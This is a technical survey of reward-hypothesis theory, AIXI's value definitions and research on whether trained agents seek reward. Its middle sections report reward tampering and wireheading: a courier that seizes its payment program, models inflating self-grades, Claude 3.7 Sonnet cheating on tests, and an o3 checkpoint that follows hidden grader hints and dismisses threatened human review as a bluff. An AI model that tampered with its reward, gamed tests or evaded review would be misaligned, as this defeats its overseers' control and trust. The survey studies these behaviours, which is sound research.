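Bowling and colleagues asked which goals satisfy the reward hypothesis. They define a goal as a preference between gambles, where a gamble assigns probabilities to finite histories. A discounted sum of Markov rewards represents the goal exactly when the preference meets five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. A designer who cannot compare justice with mercy fails this condition.
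2. Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: a designer who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between them is exactly as good as the banana.
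5. Temporal indifference: placing the same step $t$ before two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on $t$.

The first four conditions are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theorem. They guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks all gambles in the order of the designer's preferences. The condition about time turns this function into a sum of rewards:

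$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. The discount may vary from step to step, so the result covers ordinary discounting, episodes and average reward.

The lamp example violates the condition about time. If the robot has lit red in the first room, blue is better in the second. Since $\gamma(t)$ cannot be negative, blue in the second room must also be better when considered alone. But if the robot has lit blue in the first room, red is better in the second, so red must be better alone. No reward and discount satisfy both. The problem disappears if the state includes the color of the first lamp, because the reward can then be 1 for lighting a different color in the second room.

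Memory does not help when independence fails, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals with a limit on an average. Suppose a van should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 1 unit of fuel on average. The fast route delivers 10 parcels and uses 2 units, while the slow route delivers 4 and uses 1, so the designer prefers the slow route. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the van stays at home. The fast route then delivers 5 parcels on average for 1 unit, within the limit, and the slow route delivers 2. The designer now prefers the fast route, although the coin flip adds the same chance of staying at home to both.

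One can respond that such a preference is irrational or that the hypothesis is false. Bowling and colleagues specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without choosing between these responses. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers should relax three of the field's assumptions, including this hypothesis.

### One final reward for a whole history

Wyeth and Hutter note that results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not apply to AIXI, whose rewards may depend on the whole history. This makes it easier for the designer to write a goal as a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues point out that, under the first four conditions alone, the designer can always set the reward equal to the change in utility. If $u(h)$ is the utility of the history so far, the next step $t$ earns $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and the rewards add up to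 the utility of the complete history.

For a lifetime of $m$ steps there is an even simpler scheme. Let $s$ be any score of complete histories, based on actions and observations, with lowest value $s_{\min}$ and a higher maximum $s_{\max}$. The reward-giver pays 0 at every step before the last and then

$$r_m = \frac{s(h_{1:m}) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total reward is the score rescaled. If the agent always reaches step $m$, the policy with the highest expected total reward also has the highest expected score. Discounting does not change this, because the only nonzero reward gets the same weight in every history. If the percepts stop early, the total reward is 0, the same as in the worst complete history.

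Suppose a courier can make up to 10 deliveries a day, and the designer cares only about its worst day. Deliveries of 3, 5 and 2 on three days earn these rewards:

| Day | Deliveries | Worst day so far | One final reward | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under either scheme, the courier prefers three days of 4 deliveries, worth 0.4, to days of 9, 9 and 1, worth 0.1. A reward for each delivery would favor the uneven plan, which delivers 19 parcels instead of 12. The designer can remove the negative rewards from the last column by adding 1 to every reward and halving the result, which works because every history has three steps.

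The single final reward arrives after AIXI's last action, so AIXI can never use it to find out what the score is. Silver and colleagues similarly say that learning from long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. AlphaZero also receives its reward at the end of a game, but it plays many games and can learn from the earlier ones. AIXI would need the scoring rule in its observations, or rewards along the way as in the last column.

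Either scheme also requires a reward-giver with a complete memory. Hutter's imagined agent with a video camera would produce a history of about 35 terabytes over its lifetime. A computer can store that much, but nobody can list a separate score for each possible history, so in practice the score has to come from a rule someone can write down or a judgment someone can make.

### What the final reward cannot reach

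The construction covers every goal that amounts to the expected score of a history. It excludes goals that depend on the gamble itself, such as a penalty on variance. Suppose a designer values a gamble at its average total minus four times the variance. Certain totals of 1 and 2 are then worth 1 and 2, but an even chance of either is worth only 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. No expected score can rank the coin flip below both certain totals, because the flip's score is the average of theirs.

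Rewards also cannot depend directly on facts that leave no trace in the percepts. Suppose a courier locks a parcel in a box that nobody ever opens. The history may be the same whether the parcel is intact or broken, so any score of the history gives both cases the same reward. The reward-giver could set the reward to the probability that the parcel is intact, given everything in the history. If the reward-giver's probabilities match the agent's, maximizing this reward also maximizes the chance of an intact parcel. But if those probabilities are wrong about what happens inside the box, no percept will correct them.

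If the reward-giver can open the box, the reward can depend on what they find and so pass that information to the agent. The limit therefore concerns what neither the agent nor the reward-giver observes, as well as what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Abel and colleagues give an example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never visits, so no reward can distinguish them. AIXI's access to the whole history does not help, because both policies produce the same history.

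### Encoding a goal and pursuing it

Suppose the courier from the table takes over the payment program on the second day, makes no deliveries and sets its final reward to 1. Its worst day has 0 deliveries, so the designer's rule would give a reward of 0. The rule still encodes the goal correctly, but it no longer determines the courier's reward. AIXI values this plan at 1 if it expects the takeover to succeed, as with other seizures of the reward signal.

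The theorems on expressing goals assume that the agent always receives the reward that the reward function specifies. They therefore address whether a reward function can encode a goal, but not whether an agent that maximizes received reward will pursue it. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that the agent can compute from its own observations and rewards that an outside observer supplies. The agent can intercept only the rewards that the observer supplies.

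A designer can also fail without any tampering. The pebble reward in *Reward is enough* perfectly encodes "collect round pebbles", but Vamplew and colleagues object to what an agent might do to collect them. A human judge adds another way to fail because the judge, like BoMAI's operator, can reward only what looks good.

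## Whether trained agents maximize reward (2022–2026)

AIXI is defined by a formula that selects the actions with the highest expected reward. Developers train a neural network without such a formula, by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward shapes the network, but the network does not necessarily try to get reward.

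### What reward does to a network

REINFORCE, a simple training method from 1992, changes the weights $\theta$ after each action $a$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid h).$$

Here $\pi_{\theta}(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the network chooses action $a$ after history $h$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The step size is $\alpha$, the reward is $r$, and the baseline $b$ is usually an average of recent rewards. The update makes an action more likely if its reward exceeds the baseline and less likely if its reward falls below it.

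In AIXI the reward is part of the percept, so every hypothesis has to predict it. REINFORCE uses the reward only to update the network, which may never receive it as an input and does not need to predict it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner concludes that networks trained by reinforcement learning probably won't care primarily about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. AIXI always has this preference, because finishing a task without reward adds nothing to the expected sum of rewards it maximizes.

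In one of Turner's examples, whenever a robot puts trash in the bin, a person presses a button that triggers an update. The update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern trash and bins. The robot may later work out what the button does, but no update has strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

How strongly REINFORCE reinforces pressing the button depends on how often the network already presses it. Suppose pressing gives a reward of 1, putting trash away gives 0.6, and the network presses with probability $p$. The average update then raises the log-odds of pressing by $\alpha\,p(1-p)(1-0.6)$. This is $0.1\,\alpha$ at $p = 1/2$, about 250,000 times smaller at $p = 10^{-6}$, and 0 if the network never presses. AIXI can choose the button without ever having pressed it, because its hypotheses predict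 the reward for pressing.

Some learning algorithms provably converge to the reward-maximizing policy. Turner replies that the conditions of these proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimizers. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it did not produce animals whose goal is to spread their genes. If a robot gets reward only at a goal tile, which is also the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal tile and red things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, cites a real case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

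His last argument resembles the proof that realistic agents keep their utility functions. A robot that cares about tidiness has a reason not to press the button if it foresees that doing so would teach it to care about the button.

### AIXI as a model of trained systems

Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, writing that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. The earlier results don't support "always", because whether AIXI attempts a takeover depends on its chance of success, its reward for honest work and what it has learned about the source of its reward. The exception for constant rewards is right, because every policy then has the same value as long as the percepts continue.

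He considers all this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit. *From AGI to ASI*, by contrast, puts AIXI at the top of its scale of machine intelligence. The scale ranks agents by expected reward, so an agent that never seizes its reward signal loses points in every environment where seizing it yields more reward. An agent must therefore seize the signal in those environments to get close to the top of the scale, but it could be very good at ordinary tasks without doing so.

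### Replies to Turner

One reply is that the argument covers too few algorithms. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust behavior directly without building a model of the world. A system that predicts the reward of each plan before acting is closer to AIXI, and it could choose to press the button without ever having pressed it before.

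Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, but thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He cites the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on the tests meant to check its code. Turner distinguishes such cheating from reward-seeking, since a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without caring about the reward itself.

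The strongest reply concerns language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. By then they have already learned what a reward is and what a grader scores highly, so $p$ in the formula above may start well above zero. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analyzed this case, and later conceded that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

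*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, gives a toy model of this. On each attempt at a task, the network either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to the task. Each approach improves with use, and part of the improvement carries over to other tasks. With a single task, reasoning about reward becomes dominant only if it starts out more successful or improves much faster. With many tasks, the network can practice reasoning about reward on all of them, but it gets little practice at a task-specific skill outside that skill's own task. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become dominant, and the relationship follows a power law.

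The prediction follows from assumptions that the post calls unrealistic. Reasoning about reward must raise scores on average and transfer between tasks at least as well as the local skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at the task does not help a network that reasons about reward. One commenter would add a penalty for learning each skill, and notes that arithmetic also transfers between tasks but is not reward-seeking. The post proposes experiments on small language models to check the assumptions but reports none.

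### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control over their own reward. They begin with a lemma. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulating action is always available and always pays 1, and no honest action pays more than $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Then, for every discount factor $\gamma$,

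$$Q^*(s, a_{\text{manipulate}}) - Q^*(s, a_{\text{task}}) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0,$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An honest step loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, and later rewards cannot make up the loss because manipulation already pays the maximum at every step.

In the experiment, the models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic or summarized news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds of REINFORCE under one of three conditions:

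- Control: an external score, such as a match with the right answer, is the reward.
- Honest: the model also grades its own answer, but the external score is still the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade is the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the external score. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 and the rest is overconfidence. Part of that overconfidence may come from the external score, which measures overlap with a reference summary and so is lower for a good summary that uses different words. For film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20.

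The lemma describes a reward maximizer, but a model need not be one to inflate its grades. Suppose a model gives itself 0.9 on one answer and 0.6 on another, with a baseline of 0.75. REINFORCE makes the first grade more likely and the second less likely, the baseline rises, and the process repeats until nearly every grade is close to 1. The model does not need to know that the grade is its reward. Under Selfgrade, correctness does not affect the reward, which may be why Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

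The experiment therefore shows a habit that training reinforced. Africa and Ting never gave the models a choice between reward and a finished task. They warn that larger models might resist inflation or exploit it more subtly.

### A capped reward and a reset button

In the self-grading experiment, an agent that cheats gets the maximum reward forever. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests a reward whose total is capped, so that tampering cannot yield more than doing the task. The agent moves through a small grid called DoorKey, where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, which shrinks slightly the longer the agent takes.

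The agent also has three "needs", which are to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows over time, up to a maximum of 1. The drive $D$ is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75, and the extra reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

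In some runs, one action resets all needs to 0. Taking it at the start earns a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step for 100 steps with no relief, the drive rises to 1.17. The agent loses 1.17 in reward over those steps, and taking the action again only recovers that loss.

An episode that never reaches the goal is therefore worth at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts at the settings with a reset action and found that each had a route to the goal worth at least 1.46. The best policy presses once or twice and still solves the task. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, in 20 runs per setting, each with a different random seed. A run counted as solved if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

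With the reset action, 2 of 80 DoorKey runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid, KeyCorridor, the results were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. At one DoorKey setting, Metoyer also charged the agent for each press:

| Cost per press | Runs solved (of 20) | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 | 0% |

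PPO with the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. The extra reward thus helped when the agent had to work for it and hurt when the agent could reset its needs without effort.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so Metoyer's term for the failure, wireheading, does not fit them well. At the setting in the table they pressed less often than chance, which would be 14% of steps, and at a faster growth rate they pressed more often. They collected about 0.7 reward per episode, less than half of what the best route to the goal yields. An agent that maximized reward would have solved the task, so the result shows neither reward-seeking nor a strong habit of pressing. Metoyer's more cautious summary is that PPO fails to learn the task and its press rate adjusts to how fast the needs grow.

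Metoyer offers an untested explanation. A random agent presses about 91 times in a long episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns most of the cap. The rare reward for reaching the goal then competes with many small rewards for relieving those needs.

The cap removed a maximizer's incentive to give up the task. A planner like AIXI that knew this environment would press early and go to the goal. But even with the cap, PPO rarely learned to reach the goal when it could reset its needs without penalty. The experiment covers two small grids and one learning algorithm. Metoyer made the comparison with the best routes after the training runs and assumed an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 window. Metoyer also reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses set down in advance failed, including the prediction that agents would keep pressing with a penalty of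 0.1.

### Language models that reason about their grader

In 2024 Denison and colleagues found that language models trained on tasks they could game went on, in very rare cases, to tamper with their own reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language-model agents into text versions of small safety tests. As Metoyer summarizes the results, reinforcement learning locked the agents into locally high-reward strategies before they discovered safer ones. That looks like a reinforced habit, although in at least one test the exploit also earned more reward, so a reward maximizer would have done the same.

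OpenAI's test of its own models gives stronger evidence of reward-seeking. OpenAI found that, as capabilities training went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded, rewarded or overseen. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) isolates this tendency. The prompt asks for one kind of number, while a stray block of text hints that a grader rewards another kind. The paper measures how often the model follows the hint.

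A late training checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released model, which had also had safety training. It did so whether the hint described a reward, a score or a grade, but not when it described a cost or a loss. It decoded the hint even when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In such cases, it often reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

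In this test, the model acted on its beliefs about reward instead of following a direct instruction, which a habit tied to one task would not explain. A broader habit might explain it if training had taught the model that text about grading reveals the real task. The result does not show tampering, because the model could not change its actual reward.

Commenters also dispute why the model would want the reward. One argues that a model hiding a long-term goal would not give itself away so easily, so this one probably wants reward in the current episode for its own sake. The experimenter who replies thinks nobody can currently tell, because a model with no safety training had little reason to hide misbehavior, whatever its goals.

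Reading the model's reasoning does not settle the question, because OpenAI points out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs cause the behavior. For example, one could lead a model to believe that its grader likes short answers, then that it likes long ones, and compare what it writes. AIXI would count as reward-seeking on any such test by construction. An assistant that wants to please whoever reads its work might too, so the definition covers more than Turner's reward optimizers. A reward-seeker can also fail to get reward, because, as Apollo Research observes, its beliefs about what the grader rewards may be wrong.

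## Utilities for histories that end early (2015–2026)

AIXI's formula must assign a value to every future the agent considers, including futures in which the percepts stop. The usual convention counts the rewards received before the end and adds nothing afterwards. Hutter's 2005 definition for an endless future handled such histories differently. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter generalized the usual convention in a theory that also covers utility functions.

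### Two definitions of value

For an endless future, Hutter's 2005 book calculates the expected total reward up to a last step $m$ and then lets $m$ grow without limit:

$$W^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}} \nu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,a_{t:m})\,(\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m).$$

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call this the iterative value. They describe it as the natural adaptation of minimax search, which finds the best move in games such as chess. The recursive value instead combines the next reward with the value of what follows:

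$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)\,\big(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{1:t})\big).$$

Both definitions give the same value if the percepts never stop. If they can stop, the recursive value weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, while the iterative value weights every reward by the probability that the agent is still receiving percepts at step $m$. In the limit as $m$ grows, the iterative value counts only the rewards in histories that never end.

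In the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 without risk, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the percepts before that reward arrives. An agent that always takes action 2 survives $m$ steps with probability $2^{-m}$, and its discounted total never exceeds 2, so its iterative value is 0. Its recursive value is 2/3 because this definition includes the rewards received before the end. Leike and Hutter consider the recursive value "arguably the correct one", and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also uses it as the main definition.

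Both definitions assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The iterative value gives strange results when rewards are negative. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −1 at every step and can end its percepts whenever it likes. Ending them after 1,000 steps has an iterative value of 0, the same as ending them immediately, because ending them cancels the earlier negative rewards. The recursive value favors ending them immediately.

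Adding a constant to every reward can change how the iterative value ranks policies, as it can for the recursive value. Adding $b$ to every reward adds $b$ times the probability of surviving forever to a policy's iterative value, and that probability can differ between policies.

### Why the recursive value is easier to approach

When rewards are nonnegative, a longer horizon never lowers the recursive total, but it can lower the iterative total. If an environment gives reward 1 and then ends, the iterative total is $\gamma_1$ for a horizon of one step and 0 for a horizon of two. An algorithm that stops computing early may therefore overestimate the iterative total.

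Leike and Hutter show how this affects computability by building environments whose rewards depend on whether programs halt. In one, the agent chooses between a reward of 1/2 forever and an option that gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts and ends the percepts if it doesn't. They add this environment to the mixture with enough weight that the two choices always differ in value by at least 1/8. The actions of an agent that always stayed within 1/9 of the best value would therefore show which programs halt, so no algorithm can compute those actions exactly. An algorithm can still approach the right choice by running the program, guessing the first option, and switching to the second if the program halts.

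For the iterative value, the reward of 1 continues only as long as a program halts on input 1, then on input 2, and so on, and the percepts end at the first failure. A failure at input 1,000 makes the whole sequence of rewards worthless, so the agent has to know whether the program halts on every input. No ordinary computer is certain to settle on the right answer, even if it can revise its guess forever. Under the recursive value with ordinary geometric discounting, a failure at input 1,000 hardly matters, because rewards so far ahead have almost no weight.

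Choosing an exactly optimal action is harder than choosing a nearly optimal one under either definition, because an algorithm may never determine that two actions have exactly the same value.

Missing probability can also mislead an agent that has no reward. Leike and Hutter give the example of an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers percepts that are hard to predict. It considers two environments equally likely. Action A returns a percept only 10% of the time, but that percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action B returns 0 half the time in both environments. If an action returns no percept, the history ends. Using the raw probabilities, the agent scores A at about 0.43 and B at 0.5, so it chooses B, although B cannot teach it anything about which environment it is in. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem.

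### Expected utility over finite and infinite histories

Researchers who had proposed utility functions for AIXI, including AlexMennen and Hibbard, had not worked out how to treat histories that end in general. Wyeth and Hutter first prove that a semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution $P$ over all finite and infinite histories. The probability missing from the semimeasure after a finite history becomes the probability that the history ends there.

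If the agent always takes action 2 in the perilous environment, $P$ gives probability 1/2 to ending before any reward, 1/4 to ending after one reward, 1/8 to ending after two, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so infinite histories have probability 0.

The designer can now choose a utility function $u$ that gives a number to every finite and every infinite history, and the agent maximizes

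$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u} = \int u\;dP_{\xi^{\pi}},$$

the average of $u$ over the histories that policy $\pi$ can produce under the mixture $\xi$. The percept no longer needs to contain a reward. If $u$ is the discounted sum of the rewards received before the history ends, this is the recursive value. In the perilous environment, a history that ends after $n$ rewards of 2 has utility $2(1-2^{-n})$, and the average is again 2/3.

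Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Discounted sums of bounded rewards satisfy this because rewards after many steps add little to the total.

If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no best policy. In the paper's example, the agent receives a reward only the first time it takes action 1, and at step $t$ that reward is $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. The utility function is not continuous because the history of waiting forever shares arbitrarily long initial segments with histories whose utility is close to 1. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the function becomes continuous, and the best time to take action 1 is step 2, for a discounted reward of 0.125.

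Continuity also guarantees that utility is bounded. If it were unbounded, then because there are only finitely many possible first pairs of action and percept, utility would have to be unbounded over the possible continuations of at least one pair. The same argument applies at every later step, which gives an infinite history along which utility over the possible continuations is always unbounded. This contradicts continuity. The divergence that de Blanc found for unbounded utilities therefore cannot occur here.

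The continuity condition excludes some reasonable goals. A designer might assign 1 to histories in which the agent never breaks a parcel and 0 to all others. Two histories can then be identical for a million steps but have utilities 1 and 0, because the agent breaks a parcel at the next step in one and never breaks any in the other. This goal still has a best policy, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a best policy to exist. The designer could make the goal continuous by subtracting less for a broken parcel the later the break occurs.

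### Death or ignorance

Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. On this reading, the designer has to decide what a life that ends early is worth, and $u$ specifies this value for every finite history.

Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. On this reading, a program in the mixture that stops printing makes no prediction about what comes next, but the world may go on. The agent then knows that some probability belongs to the continuations of a history, but not how to divide it among them.

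Imprecise probability theory represents such ignorance by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that mostly economists and decision theorists have used this theory. An agent with a credal set chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected value over the set, as though an adversary picked the distribution.

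The credal set of a semimeasure $\nu$, also called its core, contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. In Wyeth and Hutter's example with binary sequences, $\nu$ gives "0" and "1" probability 1/4 each, so half the probability is missing. The core contains distributions that give "1" any probability from 1/4 to 3/4.

### The Choquet integral

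The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, extends the ordinary average to probabilities that do not add up. If $f$ is never negative, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^{\infty}\nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

One adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that $f$ is at least $b$. With ordinary probabilities, the result is the expected value of $f$.

Suppose a binary sequence pays 3 if it starts with 1 and 1 if it starts with 0. Every sequence pays at least 1, so the levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1. Only sequences starting with 1 reach the levels from 1 to 3, and $\nu$ gives them probability 1/4, so these levels contribute 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The integral is 1.5. This matches the lowest average in the core, where "1" has probability 1/4 and "0" has 3/4. The agreement is general. Wyeth and Hutter cite a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler that implies, for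 bounded $f$,

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \min_{p\,\in\,\text{core}(\nu)}\int f\,dp.$$

They also show that using the Choquet integral amounts to giving each history that ends early the utility of its worst possible continuation, so the designer needs to define $u$ only for infinite histories.

The size of the penalty for ending depends on the goal. Suppose a courier is due to work for three days, but the percepts stop after it delivers 3 parcels on the first day and 5 on the second. If utility is the total number of deliveries, the worst continuation adds nothing, so the history has utility 8. If utility is the smallest number of deliveries on any day, the worst continuation has no deliveries on the third day, so the history has utility 0.

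By Theorem 11, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. This is because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to what the agent has already received. AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore acts the same whether one interprets its missing probability as death or as ignorance with a pessimistic decision rule.

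### The perilous environment again

In the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so Theorem 11 does not apply. The worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of always taking action 2 is therefore higher than the standard value.

The calculation is short. The agent gets at least 1 per step in every continuation, which is worth 1 in total. It gets an additional 1 at step $t$ if it has survived that long, with probability $2^{-t}$ and discount weight $2^{-t}$. The Choquet value is

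$$1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots = \tfrac43.$$

Always taking action 1 has value 1 under every definition, so the ranking depends on the treatment of ended histories:

| Treatment of ended histories | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them (iterative value) | 1 | 0 |
| Count rewards before the end (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Assume the worst continuation (Choquet) | 1 | 4/3 |
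| Rescale the probabilities so that percepts never end | 1 | 2 |

The pessimistic rule recommends the dangerous action because the worst continuation it allows, a reward of 1 forever, is as good as taking the safe action.

### Invariance under shifts

Under the Choquet integral, shifting and rescaling rewards no longer change the agent's choices. Every distribution $p$ in the core is an ordinary probability distribution over infinite histories. Replacing each reward $r_k$ with $ar_k + b$ therefore gives

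$$\min_{p}\,\mathbf{E}_p\Big[\sum_k \gamma_k(a r_k + b)\Big] = a\,\min_{p}\,\mathbf{E}_p\Big[\sum_k\gamma_k r_k\Big] + b\sum_k\gamma_k .$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not change their order. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the perilous environment makes the values 0 and 1/3, and adding 1 makes them 2 and 7/3. Action 2 leads by 1/3 in both cases, whereas under the recursive value adding 1 and subtracting 1 give opposite rankings.

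The Choquet value is the value an agent gets if death gives it the lowest possible reward at every step. When the designer shifts the rewards, this lowest reward shifts too. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 would treat the end of its percepts as a reward of −1 forever, so unlike AIμ under the recursive value, it would not seek death. The reward range could then no longer serve as the tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggest.

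The designer still affects how cautious the agent is by choosing the list of possible rewards, even if some of them never occur. Adding an unused reward of 0 to the perilous environment lowers the value of always taking action 2 from 4/3 to 2/3, so the agent avoids the risk. With an unused reward of −10, the value falls to −10 + 12 × 1/3 = −6. In this environment, the agent takes the risk only if the lowest listed reward is above 1/2.

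### Computability and negative rewards

Theorem 16 covers utility functions on infinite histories that are nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below. For these functions, the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the combined probabilities of policy and environment are. The best achievable value is lower semicomputable if the environment is.

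Negative rewards break this property when an ended history keeps only the rewards it has received. Consider an environment that pays −0.5 at every step, with discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and suppose the lowest possible reward is −1. An algorithm that simulates the environment finds the percepts one at a time:

| Steps found so far | Estimate if nothing follows | Estimate with the worst continuation |
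|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| 3 | −0.4375 | −0.5625 |
| All | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the middle column, each newly found percept lowers the estimate, so the algorithm approaches the value from above. In the last column, each one raises the estimate, so the algorithm approaches the value from below. Theorem 16 assumes nonnegative utilities, but shifting all utilities by the same amount only adds a constant to the value, so the argument extends to any bounded range, provided the lower limit and the total discount weight are computable.

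Leike and Hutter had shown that AIXI's nearly optimal actions are limit-computable when rewards are nonnegative, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem does not directly improve this result. The theorem can, however, help prove that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of the proof system that AIXItl uses.

Some sensible utility functions do not fit the Choquet form. For example, a designer who prefers a quiet shutdown to the worst possible future would give ended histories a higher utility than their worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter's general definition allows such utility functions, but the value may no longer be lower semicomputable.

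### The case for and against pessimism

The main drawback of the Choquet integral is that the agent always assumes the worst about what it cannot predict. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a familiar path gives a reward of 0.75 per step. An unfamiliar door gives 0.8 per step under 90% of the agent's beliefs, while the other 10% make no prediction. The Choquet integral counts the missing 10% as a reward of 0, so the door is worth 0.72 and the agent stays on the path. If the agent assumed a reward of 0.5 for the missing 10%, the door would be worth 0.77 and the agent would open it.

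An agent cannot plan well for events it cannot predict, so unpredicted futures will probably go worse than planned ones. This is a reason to expect less than 0.8 behind the door, but not to assume 0. Wyeth and Hutter concede that viewing semimeasures as imprecise probabilities does not by itself justify pessimism. They suggest looking instead for a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities. They also plan to study a larger class of utility functions that are harder to compute.

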